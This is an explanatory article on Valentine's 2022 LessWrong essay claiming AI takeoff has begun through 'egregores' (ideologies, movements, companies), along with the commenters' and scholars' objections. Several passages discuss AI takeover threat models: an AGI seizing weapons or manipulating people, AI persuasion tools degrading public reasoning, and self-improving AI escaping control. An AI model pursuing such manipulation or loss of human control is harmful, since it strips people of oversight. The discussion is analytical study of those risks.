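# Valentine's "We're already in AI takeoff" (2022): the argument and the dispute over it

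## The post, its author and the argument in outline

"We're already in AI takeoff" is an essay by Michael "Valentine" Smith, a former teacher of reasoning skills who writes as Valentine. It appeared on 8 March 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in clear thinking and the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of the site's readers fear that machines far more capable than people will escape human control. Valentine argues that something similar has already begun outside computers. He holds that ideologies, companies and political movements are intelligent beings that think with human brains and pursue their own goals, often at people's expense. He concludes that anyone who wants AI to turn out well should begin with the state of human minds.

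The essay takes about seven minutes to read, and the discussion beneath it is much longer. In September 2026, LessWrong's *Egregores* page, as shown on the alternative reading site GreaterWrong, listed the essay with a score of 153 from readers' votes and 118 comments. Valentine answered many of the critics in the comments, and some of the replies go well beyond the essay.

### Valentine, CFAR and the change of 2016

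Valentine begins with an old disagreement at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on how to think better. Its teachers work on problems such as overconfident predictions, blind spots about one's own identity and plans that never get carried out. According to CFAR's *Mission* page, Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012. CFAR now lists Valentine among its former staff as senior instructor and cofounder. Valentine writes in his LessWrong profile that he joined the "rationalists", the loose community around the site, in 2011 and mostly left in late 2018.

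In its early years CFAR called itself cause-neutral, meaning that it taught thinking skills and left people to choose which problems to use them on. In December 2016, Salamon (2016) announced in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that the organisation cared about AI safety in particular, and about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. She thought the work suffered less from a shortage of supporters than from weak "collective epistemology", the ways in which a group works out together what is true. CFAR would therefore concentrate on the fairly small number of people working on such risks rather than recruit more supporters. Salamon had in mind AI researchers and graduate students, people in the effective altruism movement (who try to work out how to do the most good) and enthusiasts for the study of thinking itself. The general workshops would continue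 but receive less direct attention. Readers of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)*, published the same month, found it heavy with jargon, and one asked for evidence that CFAR's trainees were unusually well placed to help the world.

Zolayvar (2016), in *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission*, opened the change of purpose to public comment on 16 December. Salamon replied there with a formula for the new purpose, "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", but added that she had not yet found a clear way to say what she meant.

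Valentine opposed the move. That December, Salamon acknowledged that he and Galef had joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation, and that she had handled the matter badly. A little over five years later, Valentine wrote that when he opposed the move he was far more interested in feeling wronged by people and institutions than in doing anything real, and that he hid this from himself. But he still thinks the reason he gave was sound, and the essay is his attempt to spell it out. He ends by supporting "rationality for its own sake, period", which is the first half of Salamon's formula without the second.

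Salamon and Valentine both believed that poor thinking holds back work on AI risk more than a lack of supporters does. Salamon wanted to train people's thinking because the risk was urgent. Valentine sees the urgency as part of the problem. He thinks feeling desperate to act makes people think worse and leaves them easier to exploit.

### The vocabulary

Valentine wrote for readers who already knew LessWrong's jargon, and the argument depends on some of it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Alignment is the task of making a system's goals fit what people want or value. LessWrong's entry *AI Takeoff* defines takeoff as the passage of an AGI from some threshold, often "human-level", to superintelligence and the power to control civilisation's fate. The site's contributors disagree mainly about whether this would take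 years or days. They all assume a digital machine, but Valentine's title uses the term without that condition.

LessWrong writers call a powerful agent "Friendly", with a capital F, if its goals serve human good, and "unFriendly" if they do not. An unFriendly agent need not hate anyone. This view draws on orthogonality, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom made well known. It holds that high intelligence can serve any goal, so a very clever system may skillfully pursue something worthless or harmful. Valentine claims that people can already watch this happen. His example is greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kind to the environment to sell more. He ties it to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which says that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. Shoppers use green labels as a sign of good conduct, so a firm that wants their money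 works on the label and may leave its conduct unchanged. Valentine attributes this to the larger system that rewards profit rather than to the firm's management.

A meme, as Richard Dawkins defined it in 1976, is an idea, phrase or practice that spreads by copying from mind to mind. Memes often spread in mutually supporting groups called memeplexes, such as religions. *Memetic Mythology for the End Times* also counts governments and currencies as memeplexes. In a Facebook post written before the essay, Valentine said he often called the beings he describes "memes", but that "memeplex" might be more accurate because he meant clusters of memes that preserve themselves. In the essay he prefers "hypercreature" and "egregore", a term from the occult tradition.

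### Where egregores come from

The word "egregore" comes from a Greek adjective meaning "wakeful". In the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish text, it refers to the watchers, a class of angels. Jan Potocki still used it this way in his novel *The Manuscript Found in Saragossa*, where the egregores are the most illustrious of the fallen angels. In both works, these beings exist independently of any human group.

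Historians of the occult disagree about who changed the meaning. René Guénon, a French writer on esotericism, credited Éliphas Lévi with first using "egregore" for the collective being of a group, and complained that Lévi had justified this with an improbable derivation from the Latin *grex*, "flock". Mark Stavish, who published a book on egregores in 2018, finds the old watchers still present in Lévi's *Le Grand Arcane* (1868), which describes "terrible beings" that crush people without pity because they do not know that people exist. A LessWrong reader would recognise the type, since the standard worry about an unFriendly AI is also that it would be indifferent to people.

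By the late twentieth century the collective sense was common among esoteric writers. In 1987 Gaetan Delaforge described an egregore as a kind of group mind that arises when people consciously come together for a common purpose. Writers disagreed about how far such a mind could act by itself. Guénon, who preferred the term "collective entity", thought of it as a force built up by a group's members, past and present, which grew with the group's age and numbers but contained nothing above the human level. Others gave it more independence. Joscelyn Godwin warned that a group which makes an egregore must afterwards satisfy its "unlimited appetite for their future devotion". Valentine uses similar language when he asks people who work on alignment which egregore they are feeding. He insists, though, that he means nothing supernatural, and that he no more assumes a ghost in a social movement than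 in a person he treats as an intelligent agent.

On LessWrong, the word "egregore" does not refer to spirits. Contributors to the site's page on the term apply it to any group of people that behaves like a single creature, and give "America" and "Microsoft" as examples. They describe egregores as programs that run on groups of people and tend to keep themselves going, often against the interests of their members. They leave open whether egregores have minds, noting that a human mind is itself a collective of neurons. This wording dates from a May 2026 edit, so it is a poor guide to what readers understood by the word in 2022. Valentine, however, knew the idea well before then. The page lists his February 2018 post "The Intelligent Social Web", which scored higher than the takeoff essay. The word was still in use on LessWrong in November 2025, when Jan Kulveit wrote about "cyborg egregores".

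The best-known forerunner on the rationalist side is Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), which one commenter urged Valentine to read, calling it "quite adjacent" to his claims. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god who demanded the sacrifice of children, stands for everything cruel in modern society. Alexander asks who keeps the system going if everyone hates it, and answers that competition does. For instance, fish farmers around a lake each save money by switching off the filter that keeps the water clean, but when enough of them do it, they all end up poorer than if everyone had left the filters on, an outcome no farmer wanted or could have prevented alone. The essay remains influential. In December 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, called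 it one of the foundational works, at least for him, on how systems of many agents behave over the long run.

LessWrong's contributors now count Moloch as an egregore made up of all coordination failures. This blurs a difference between Alexander and Valentine that matters for Valentine's argument. Alexander personified the system for effect, and wrote that the device works because it brings out how far "the system isn't an agent". The horror of his fish farm example is that nobody is in charge. Valentine looks at similar cases and concludes that something is in charge, or is close enough to it that people should plan as though they had an opponent.

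### The argument in five premises

Valentine warns at the start that the essay will be "kind of punchy and under-justified", and he leaves readers to work out much of the detail because, he says, most of them are better at it than he is. The essay lacks proof, but its reasoning can be summarized in five premises.

1. **Egregores are living, competing agents that compute with human minds.** Valentine's examples include communism, Nazism, "wokism", QAnon and the flat-Earth movement; the choice is his. He holds that they compete for land, money, political power and above all for people's minds, and that the internet has made the competition much fiercer. When friends fell out during the pandemic over rival beliefs, he saw people whom egregores had "possessed".

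2. **Some egregores are already superintelligent and unFriendly.** They can do things that no individual can do or stop, and what they work towards is often bad for the people who carry them. Valentine allows for exceptions. He counts the birth of science as an early case of a Friendly egregore.

3. **Digital AGI would be the last stage of a process already under way.** The "AI" of the title runs on human brains for now. A digital AGI would complete a change of substrate, the physical stuff on which a mind runs, from brains to chips. Valentine explains in the comments why the last stage is so dangerous: once a superintelligence no longer depends on human bodies and minds, people have no hold over it. He does not suppose that some present-day movement will turn itself into software. He expects the egregores to be as surprised by AGI as everyone else.

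4. **What blocks a solution to AI risk is a lack of clear minds and common will, and egregores help to cause that lack.** If the whole world agreed that alignment mattered, Valentine writes, it would be just another problem to solve. Most people cannot look at it steadily. He blames what he calls stupefaction, a numbed state of mind, cut off from physical reality, that makes a person easy for an egregore to use. It has little to do with intelligence as tests measure it. Partly it comes about by accident, as when thousands of advertisements wear down people's sense of their own worth. Partly, he claims, egregores react against anyone who begins to shake it off, and clever people then put their cleverness into dismissing the arguments for AI risk.

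5. **So technical alignment research works at the wrong level.** Researchers treat the AGI as an external object to repair, while egregores have already shaped their idea of who they are and what they should want. Valentine thinks alignment has to happen "in first person", inside the people who attempt it. He compares this to the difference between knowing that everyone dies and hearing a doctor deliver one's own diagnosis. The practical task is to raise the "sanity waterline", the general level of clear thinking in a population, so that Friendlier egregores have a better chance of winning.

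The second and third premises depend on the first. If a movement is only a large number of people influencing each other, it may still do terrible harm, but it is hard to call it a superintelligence, and without a superintelligence, no takeoff has started in anything like the usual sense. The fourth premise mostly does not depend on the first. Someone who regards egregores as a figure of speech can still believe that fear and advertising leave people unable to think about AI, and that some companies profit from this.

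The fifth does not follow from the other four alone. Even if alignment researchers are as muddled as Valentine thinks, their technical work might still be necessary, and it might go on alongside an effort to help people think clearly. To rule this out, he argues that alignment, like building most houses, is too big for one person and so needs an organised group, which will have an egregore of its own. If that egregore is unFriendly, he expects the work to go wrong however good the mathematics. He also offers an explicit guess that making a person, or even an egregore, Friendly is far easier than making a computer Friendly, because whatever Friendliness consists of is already present in human beings. Alexander objects to this part of the argument in the comments, saying that the people who have contributed most to alignment did not get there by fighting egregores.

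## Are egregores intelligent agents?

Valentine's first two premises, about what movements are and how clever they are, both depend on an evolutionary story in which egregores that are better at holding on to people spread at the expense of the rest. Valentine does not explain how the internet speeds up this competition. Presumably a slogan now reaches more people and competes with more rivals in a week than it once did in years.

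In Valentine's account, stupefaction makes people available as hosts for egregores. Its main symptom is a loss of interest in how physical things work. Valentine's examples include how to get a lot of trucks out of a city, how to fix the plumbing, and why social distancing should mean six feet. A stupefied person drifts from such questions towards what one is supposed to think and how to avoid blame. Egregores gain from anything that produces this state, and Valentine calls the defences they evolve against clear-headed people intentional. But selection alone would have the same result without any intention, because movements that happened to discourage clear thinking would keep more of their members.

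One commenter offered superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, as a counterexample, because they read more news than the average person and yet seem unharmed. Valentine liked the example. He replied that forecasters cannot drift far from reality because they find out whether their forecasts came true, much as a basketball player who spends time online can still see whether the ball went in. Astrologers have no such check. This makes stupefaction testable, since it should be worst where people never find out that they were wrong. But a psychologist who had never heard of egregores would expect the same, because people learn badly without feedback. The claim about defences is harder to test, because an honest objection to the arguments for AI risk looks just like a defence from the outside.

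### The functional argument for agency

In a brief parenthetical, Valentine responds to readers who doubt that a movement can have a mind. He argues that intelligence is something a suitable structure does, not a separate ingredient that brains contain. In his view, people who worry about AI already accept this, since they expect computer chips to think. He concludes that any reason for calling a machine a superintelligent agent also implies that "we already have several".

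The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) took a similar view of corporations, describing them as artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents, though he thought the danger of a robot takeover was very small.

The argument shows that being made of people doesn't prevent something from being an agent, but it doesn't show that communism or QAnon is one. To show that, Valentine needs a test of agency, which the essay doesn't give.

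The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a generous test called the intentional stance. An observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts its actions from that. If the predictions are reliably right, the thing counts as having beliefs and desires, whatever its internal workings. Companies pass easily, and so do many movements. But Dennett was also willing to apply the stance to a thermostat, so passing is weak evidence of intelligence. The more important measure is how much an observer can predict with the stance that a simpler description would miss.

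Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in their book *Group Agency* (2011). An agent must have a picture of the world, have goals, and act on both in a reasonably consistent way. Consistency is surprisingly hard for groups. Suppose three directors agree to lobby if and only if a rival threatens the firm and lobbying would stop the threat. The first believes both things, the second believes only that the rival is a threat, and the third believes only that lobbying would work. A majority accepts each condition, but two of the three directors vote against lobbying. The board's votes are therefore inconsistent, although each director is consistent. To act as one agent, a group needs a procedure for resolving such conflicts.

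A company or a disciplined political party has such procedures, but the flat-Earth movement does not. If two believers contradict each other about what lies at the edge, nothing settles which view is the movement's. Valentine's list therefore mixes plausible group agents with things that are only shared beliefs. Another commenter suggested that the items on the list are really alliances. Nobody can check everything alone, so people rely on others for information and have to trust their leaders. That would explain much of the loyalty Valentine describes without assuming that a separate creature exists.

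Valentine resists demands for definitions. He thinks the academic study of memes died because its practitioners could not define a meme, whereas biologists studied living things long before they could define life. He compares the study of egregores to biology between Darwin and the discovery of DNA's structure. This is a reasonable defence of studying egregores, but it gives less support to the second premise, because calling something superintelligent requires knowing roughly which thing is supposed to be doing the thinking.

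### Tax filing as a test case

The essay has one example concrete enough to check. Americans have to file income tax returns every year although the technology exists to make it easy. Valentine accepts that lobbying is part of the reason, but says that the word only describes the action, and asks what intelligence is behind it. Particular villains are not really the cause, he argues, because a head of TurboTax who stopped serving the egregore's hunger would not keep the job. (TurboTax is tax software sold by the company Intuit.)

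Economists have an ordinary explanation, associated with Mancur Olson, that a few firms with a lot to lose will organise and lobby, while most of the millions of people who would each gain a little will not bother. A company's board also replaces a chief executive who gives away the profits, which already accounts for Valentine's point about the head of TurboTax.

Later events provide some evidence. In August 2022, five months after the essay appeared, Congress passed a law that included $15 million for a task force to design a free tax filing system run by the IRS, the federal tax agency. The IRS piloted the resulting system, Direct File, in the 2024 filing season, according to *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by TIGTA, the Treasury's tax watchdog. A senator who had helped to develop the programme said in an April 2026 speech that it saved users $160 on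 average (Congressional Record, 2026). By then, the IRS had told the 25 participating states that Direct File would not return in 2026 or the foreseeable future.

The official reasons for ending Direct File were cost and low use. IBFD's *US Treasury Ends Direct File Among States, Restoring Prior Free File Option* reports 296,531 accepted returns in the 2025 season, out of about 146 million filed, at a cost of $41 million, or $138 per accepted return. The Treasury Department (2025) preferred Free File, an older partnership with private tax companies, which covers more people and costs the government little. But low use is a weak reason to prefer Free File, since few eligible people use it either. About 1% of those eligible used Direct File, according to Nextgov's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing* (2025), while Fortune (2023) put the figure for Free File at 3%,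 after many more years in operation.

Moynihan (2026), in *Time to Resurrect Direct File?*, gives a different account, based partly on interviews with about two dozen officials who worked on the project. Sam Corcos, an official from the Trump administration's cost-cutting team DOGE, ordered the IRS to end Direct File after meeting representatives of the tax industry. The two largest firms spent more than $7 million on lobbying that year, though probably not all of it on Direct File. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Prep, GOP-Aligned Groups Lobby to End IRS' Direct File* (2025) put Intuit's spending at about $3 million by the third quarter, but this covered every issue and was only slightly above the year before. Brookings also points to Republican resistance to expanding public services.

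So Valentine's prediction did fairly well. Someone tried to change the system, and an organised opponent appeared and won. But Olson's theory predicts this too, and it also predicts which reforms are in danger. Moynihan notes that online passport renewal and better student-aid forms, both from the same period, survived the change of government, and that no powerful industry was lobbying against them. An egregore theorist could say that an egregore feeds on tax forms and not on passport forms, but would have to look at who profits to know this.

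The egregore account would be useful only if it predicted resistance that people's incomes and convictions don't explain. The tax case shows no sign of such resistance. *Intuit Offers Free Federal Tax Filing with Credit Karma Tax* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that Intuit relaunched a service in October 2026 with free federal filing and a flat $15 charge for state returns. A firm might well do this to attract customers. One could also attribute the relaunch to the egregore's hunger, but one could have given the same explanation if Intuit had raised its prices.

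Valentine is right that if the behaviour survives a change of chief executive, it makes sense to attribute it to Intuit rather than to whoever is in charge. But Intuit is a company with a board and a budget, and we don't need the idea of egregores to show that it meets List and Pettit's conditions. The larger creature Valentine sees behind the firm is a loose collection of companies, officials and politicians with no common procedure for making decisions.

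### The mutation-rate objection

Valentine argues that evolution made egregores good at capturing minds. A commenter asked why evolution should produce anything complex or powerful out of memes when they mutate so much faster than genes. Valentine replied that biological evolution matters because it is so much faster than changes in rocks and stars, and that memetic evolution now dominates biological evolution because it is faster still.

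The commenter answered that faster mutation also lowers the level of fitness a population can hold on to, because complicated machinery cannot evolve if its pieces keep breaking. He or she was relying on one undergraduate course and an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that competition between things that copy themselves is not enough for evolution to build anything elaborate. He starts from an equation due to George Price:

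change in the average of a trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

The equation describes one generation. For changes to add up over many generations, offspring have to inherit the trait accurately each time. DNA copying introduces about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population in some 768 generations and still be there when a second gene that depends on it appears. Companies have no comparably accurate form of inheritance. They occasionally spin off other companies, but these do not resemble their parents much, and if the resemblance fades within four generations, so does the effect of any earlier selection. Bankruptcy removes bad firms, but Yudkowsky regards this as a single round of selection, which adds very little to what intelligent people have already designed into the firm.

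A formula from the chemist Manfred Eigen, who studied self-copying molecules, shows how severe the problem can be. Neither Yudkowsky nor the commenter uses it, and its application to memes here is only an illustration. Take a pattern with L parts, a chance u of miscopying each part, and s times as many copies per generation as its damaged rivals. The chance that a copy comes out perfect is (1 − u)^L, so the intact pattern persists only if

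s(1 − u)^L > 1

If the pattern copies itself twice as often as its rivals (s = 2), a 1% error rate limits it to 68 parts. At 10% the limit is 6, which might be enough for a slogan, an enemy and a few rules. At DNA's error rate the limit is about 69 million. There is no agreed way to count the parts of an ideology, but rumours change noticeably after passing through only a few people, so an ideology's error rate is probably much higher than DNA's.

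Valentine also argued from history that memetic evolution is plainly powerful, since it produced civilisation, the Crusades and the Nazis. The commenter accepted the power but doubted that evolution was its source, and suggested that it might be something more like genetic drift, in which variants become common by luck.

The anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd offer Valentine a better reply than the one he gave. In 2002 they showed with mathematical models that culture can accumulate adaptations even when individuals copy badly, because learners can copy more than one person. Suppose each of five people has a 10% chance of getting a step wrong, independently of the others, and a learner copies whatever most of them do. The learner goes wrong only if at least three of the five do, which happens less than 1% of the time. In Eigen's formula, that raises the limit from 6 parts to 80.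 People who copy the majority are slow to take up a useful novelty, but they may also copy whoever is most successful, and together these habits can preserve and spread improvements.

So the mutation-rate objection does not rule egregores out, but Valentine still has to show that movements have adaptations that serve the movement at its members' expense, including defences against clear thinking. The standard examples of cumulative culture, such as boats and ways of preparing food, spread because they are useful to the people who copy them. Henrich and Boyd's models also allow for the kind of adaptation Valentine needs, but we cannot tell from them whether any particular movement has it.

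A movement can also do enormous harm without being well adapted. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that if a single mutation broke a self-copying machine's off switch, the machine could spread disastrously without evolving further. Valentine's commenter similarly said that the impact of infectious ideas matters, not the mechanism. That is a reasonable view for someone who only wants to know whether ideologies are dangerous. But the first premise depends on the mechanism, because if luck or clever organisers shaped a movement, then no egregore has learned to do anything.

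### Where the thinking happens

The same commenter asked where an egregore does its thinking. A complete copy in each believer would have only part of one brain to work with, while thinking spread across many people could go no faster than they can talk to each other. Valentine answered "Both", and said the question wrongly assumed some essence that is either in a person or not. His example was the Black Lives Matter movement and the phrase "Silence is violence", which in his account spread because it helped the movement against its opponents. He said the movement existed in its supporters, on websites and billboards, and in opponents who repeated its claims to object to them. His answer describes well how a phrase spreads, but it does not address the commenter's concern about speed and brainpower.

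Valentine conceded that unFriendly egregores have very little foresight. He wrote that they plan using the minds of stupefied people, who avoid thinking about the real future because it includes their own deaths. They plan for a symbolic future instead, and real events then surprise them.

Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, offered a more modest model, much of which he said he had learned from Valentine. He described egregores as something like emotional strategies that meet a need, spread from person to person, and evolve defences. For example, someone who feels worthless might take up a cause that makes its followers feel righteous. Sotala argued that such a strategy must be less intelligent than the whole person, because it lasts only while the person fails to notice information already held elsewhere in their brain. As he had seen in himself, a person may go to therapy or meditate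 for an unrelated reason, heal the old hurt, and find they can calmly discuss political arguments that used to madden them. The strategy does nothing to prevent this, and the person may return to therapy or meditation for further healing.

A third participant thought this underestimated egregores. They argued that an egregore that has recruited someone's brain can use all of it, and that any threat the person can see will set off the egregore's defences. Sotala replied that if this were true, nobody could ever improve their own thinking.

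But the participant objected mainly to the word "possession". People keep these beliefs because they seem to get something from them. The participant quoted a passage from the writer Gwern's work on cults, which argues that brainwashing as commonly understood hardly exists and that converts stay because the group gives them something of value. Bad reasoning doesn't prove possession either. Ordinary people argue terribly against flat-Earthers because most of them have never checked the shape of the Earth and take it on trust, which is justified in this case. And a preacher who refuses to listen to atheists may be protecting a livelihood and a way of life that would collapse without the faith.

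Sotala agreed in part. He said that the weighing-up is unconscious and that people are often quite wrong about why they believe what they do, so "possession" is an imperfect but somewhat apt description. The critic granted that it can be accurate from the outside. They still disagreed about when the defences appear. Sotala expects them to miss threats of a kind they never evolved to recognise. The critic expects them to depend on trust, so that someone who believes a process will be good for them will go through with it knowing that their beliefs may change, while someone who doesn't will resist. A therapist could in principle compare the two predictions by telling some clients beforehand that the treatment might soften their politics. In both models, the intelligence belongs to the person, with no second mind outwitting them.

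### Does "superintelligence" survive?

Companies are the strongest example for Valentine's argument, because they can hire talented people and organise their work. AI researchers have argued about companies for years. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects supporting examples, such as a hospital, which can treat far more illnesses than any one member of its staff.

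The fullest case against is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry generally credited to Yudkowsky in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. It accepts that companies are superhuman at work that can be split into many parallel pieces. No single engineer at Boeing, for example, could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But Go cannot be split up this way, and in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would not have played it much better than its best player. Yudkowsky argues that strategy is more like Go than like airliner design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee. They also cannot speed up their own thinking or improve their employees' brains.

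AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, reaches a similar verdict using Nick Bostrom's division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality types. Companies come closest to the collective type, but Bostrom reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any existing group. Companies lack the other two types altogether. For example, ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity. One reader of the site objected that ordinary minds might imitate a greater one if they were organised cleverly enough. That may be possible, but nobody in the discussion named a movement that does this.

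Scott Alexander criticizes Valentine but accepts part of the comparison. In Alexander (2018), *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, he groups companies and future AIs together as "non-human optimizers", which can know what people value and still not act on it. Facebook's employees, for example, know that time with friends matters, but the company has no incentive to use that knowledge. He also warns that the comparison has limits. The essay replies to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had used the same comparison to play down the danger from AI, whereas Valentine uses it for the opposite purpose.

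Most of the movements on Valentine's list are less able than Boeing to make use of their members' intelligence. QAnon, for example, cannot assign its best analyst to a problem or dismiss its worst. Movements do have one advantage over companies, which is their members' devotion. Yudkowsky observes that directors and employees will not go to any lengths to keep a company going, whereas people have often died for a religion or a nation. This devotion makes a movement more dangerous without making it more intelligent.

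Valentine's account of stupefaction raises a further difficulty for the second premise, which requires egregores that are both unFriendly and superintelligent. He thinks unFriendly egregores hold on to people by numbing their minds, and that they plan badly as a result. The more such an egregore depends on stupefaction, the less intelligence it has to draw on, so on his account being unFriendly tends to make an egregore less intelligent. His best candidate for a collective mind that outthinks its members is science, which he counts as Friendly. He could answer that unFriendly egregores need to be superhuman only at spreading. But a flu virus is also better at spreading than any person is at stopping it, and it isn't considered superintelligent.

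## What "takeoff" means in the post

In Valentine's third premise, digital AGI is the last stage of a process already under way. For the premise to hold, egregores must be powerful and misaligned, but they don't have to outthink people. So a reader who wouldn't call QAnon a superintelligence can still ask whether something is taking off.

### A takeoff without computers

The essay never defines takeoff, but the essay and Valentine's comments together imply that takeoff is the growth in power of unaligned intelligence, whatever it runs on, and that AGI is the point at which that intelligence no longer depends on people.

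Valentine explains this most clearly in a comment, where he names two ways an AGI could destroy humanity. It could get hold of real-world systems such as nuclear weapons, or it could manipulate people into doing its bidding. He thinks unFriendly egregores already do both. For now, he says, they have some reason to keep people alive because they run on human brains, but they would lose that reason if they moved to chips. He tells the site's readers that they are fixated on that move and are overlooking the present, when people still have some control.

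Many AI researchers fear something like the last step. But the earlier steps lack the feedback that usually drives a takeoff, in which AI helps with research that produces better AI, which then helps even more. Valentine's egregores improve by competing for people. He describes no unFriendly egregore that makes itself cleverer and then uses its added intelligence to improve itself again. He mentions only one runaway process, in a reply to Scott Alexander, and it would be good for people. A Friendly egregore might become more persuasive as more people speak for it.

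### Measures that can be checked

Others besides Valentine use "takeoff" loosely. AI Impacts describes it as AI going from a small influence in the world to an overwhelming one, and notes that the criteria for whether it has happened are generally ambiguous. Bostrom distinguished takeoffs by length, with slow ones taking decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Neither account specifies when a takeoff begins. LessWrong's own definition places the start at the point when an AGI crosses a capability threshold, often human level, so an AGI must at least exist.

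In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The growth rate g needed to double output in four years is

(1 + g)^4 = 2, so g = 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 18.9% a year

An economy growing by 4.3% a year, which is fast for a rich country, doubles in

ln 2 / ln 1.043 ≈ 16.5 years

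The world economy usually grows by about 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. By this measure, takeoff hasn't started. However, Christiano designed the test to tell slow takeoffs from fast ones, and nobody can confirm a four-year doubling until it is over. His underlying claim was that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI, which will therefore arrive in a world already changing wildly.

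Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured capability instead. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He counted a job if AI was capable of doing it, even if no company had yet used AI for it. His best guess in 2023 was about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within another year.

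He expected it to be so quick because of the feedback. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first AGI could run perhaps 100 million copies. If doubling the quality of AI software by then takes 4 million years of one researcher's work, the copies could do that much work within a month. The main doubt is whether the copies would spend most of their time waiting for new chips and long training runs.

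Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that we should watch for the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, rather than for economic growth. This point could come years before growth picks up, because the abilities needed to take power may differ from those needed to transform an economy. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace many workers, but it could still be the brains behind a political faction. He also pointed out that European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, while growth in world output did not speed up much until around 1850.

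Kokotajlo's argument helps Valentine in one respect, because it means that ordinary growth figures are no proof of safety. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that society can no longer deal with AI. "Point of no return" would have suited Valentine's concern with leverage better than "takeoff" does. But in Kokotajlo's scenarios AI systems cause the loss of control, and he lists signs to look for along the way, such as growing public alarm and smaller disasters that serve as warnings.

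### When did it begin?

Valentine gives no date for the start of his takeoff, and his examples make it hard to supply one. He cites the Crusades as evidence of what memetic evolution can do, so egregores must be at least nine centuries old. If religions and kingdoms count as egregores, then egregores have had an overwhelming influence for all of recorded history. In that case there was no takeoff in AI Impacts' sense, because there was no earlier time when their influence was small.

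The internet is a better candidate, because Valentine says it sped up the competition. That would put the start of takeoff in the 1990s and imply that movements should now form faster, hold more people and achieve more through them than before. It is plausible that they form faster, but doubtful that they achieve more, because the communist and fascist movements of the twentieth century took over whole states, including their schools and armies, and QAnon has done nothing comparable.

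Valentine describes two routes to disaster, weapons and the manipulation of minds, and weapons are easier to count. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. The remaining warheads could still cause a catastrophe, but the decline is hard to describe as an accelerating grip on weapons. Manipulation of minds may have grown in the same period. To show this, Valentine would need something like a survey, repeated over decades, of how many people have broken with friends over a political belief. He cites only friendships broken during the pandemic and doesn't compare them with an earlier period.

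Valentine therefore doesn't say what would count against his claim. If movements gain control over people, he can say takeoff is advancing, and if they lose control, he can say people still have the leverage he wants them to use. He could fix this by naming a quantity and a date, but the title would then be a historical claim that someone would have to check.

### Would AGI be a new agent?

The main objection to the third premise came from the commenter who had also raised the mutation-rate problem. They argued that a misaligned AGI would be a new agent with its own goals, not a version of any existing meme. In the standard thought experiment, an AI turns everything into paperclips, which no popular movement wants.

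Another participant suggested that people already make things rather like paperclips. There may be hundreds of times as many stuffed animals as real ones, and people put enormous effort into paperwork and slot machines that few of them would say they value. In a third reply, someone accepted that egregores often pursue things that are bad by human standards, but objected that what matters is whether their goals are related closely enough to a future AGI's that changing the egregores would probably change the AGI. The writer thought the answer was fairly clearly no.

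Valentine agreed that an AGI need not want anything that present egregores want, but replied that the important question is whether egregores will build one. He wrote that egregores are no better than people at making an AGI serve their own interests, but are "a hell of a lot better at making AGI accidentally". In his view, if nobody finds a way to align egregores, both people and egregores lose.

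This reply does not fit the essay very well. The essay describes gods at war who threaten to "step into digital form", which suggests that the same beings would continue in a new medium. In the comments Valentine says that creating AGI "just finishes moving the substrate off of humans", but he also denies that any egregore would turn into software. If the AGI is unrelated to every existing egregore, nothing has moved from brains to chips. The AGI is a new thing, and it endangers the existing egregores as much as it endangers everyone else.

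The reply makes Valentine's argument more plausible, but it leaves only a causal claim that groups nobody fully controls will produce AGI, whether or not it is good for anyone. A dry summer can cause a forest fire and is worth worrying about, but the fire doesn't start when the ground dries out. Similarly, egregores could be the most important cause of AI takeoff without being its first stage, which makes the post's title less accurate.

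Alexander doubted that even the causal claim was informative. Valentine had written that memetic forces obviously precede AGI, and Alexander answered that they precede everything, including the personal computer, which exists because people wanted one and had a culture of inventing things. The claim is informative only if it identifies which forces make a difference. Competition between AI companies is an obvious one. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would like the world to have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic warns that if AI came to improve itself without human help, rare faults could multiply until people lost control. The company continues to build advanced AI all the same. Valentine would attribute this to an egregore, and Alexander's fish farmers face the same problem. Either way, a binding agreement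 between the companies might change when AGI arrives and how carefully they build it.

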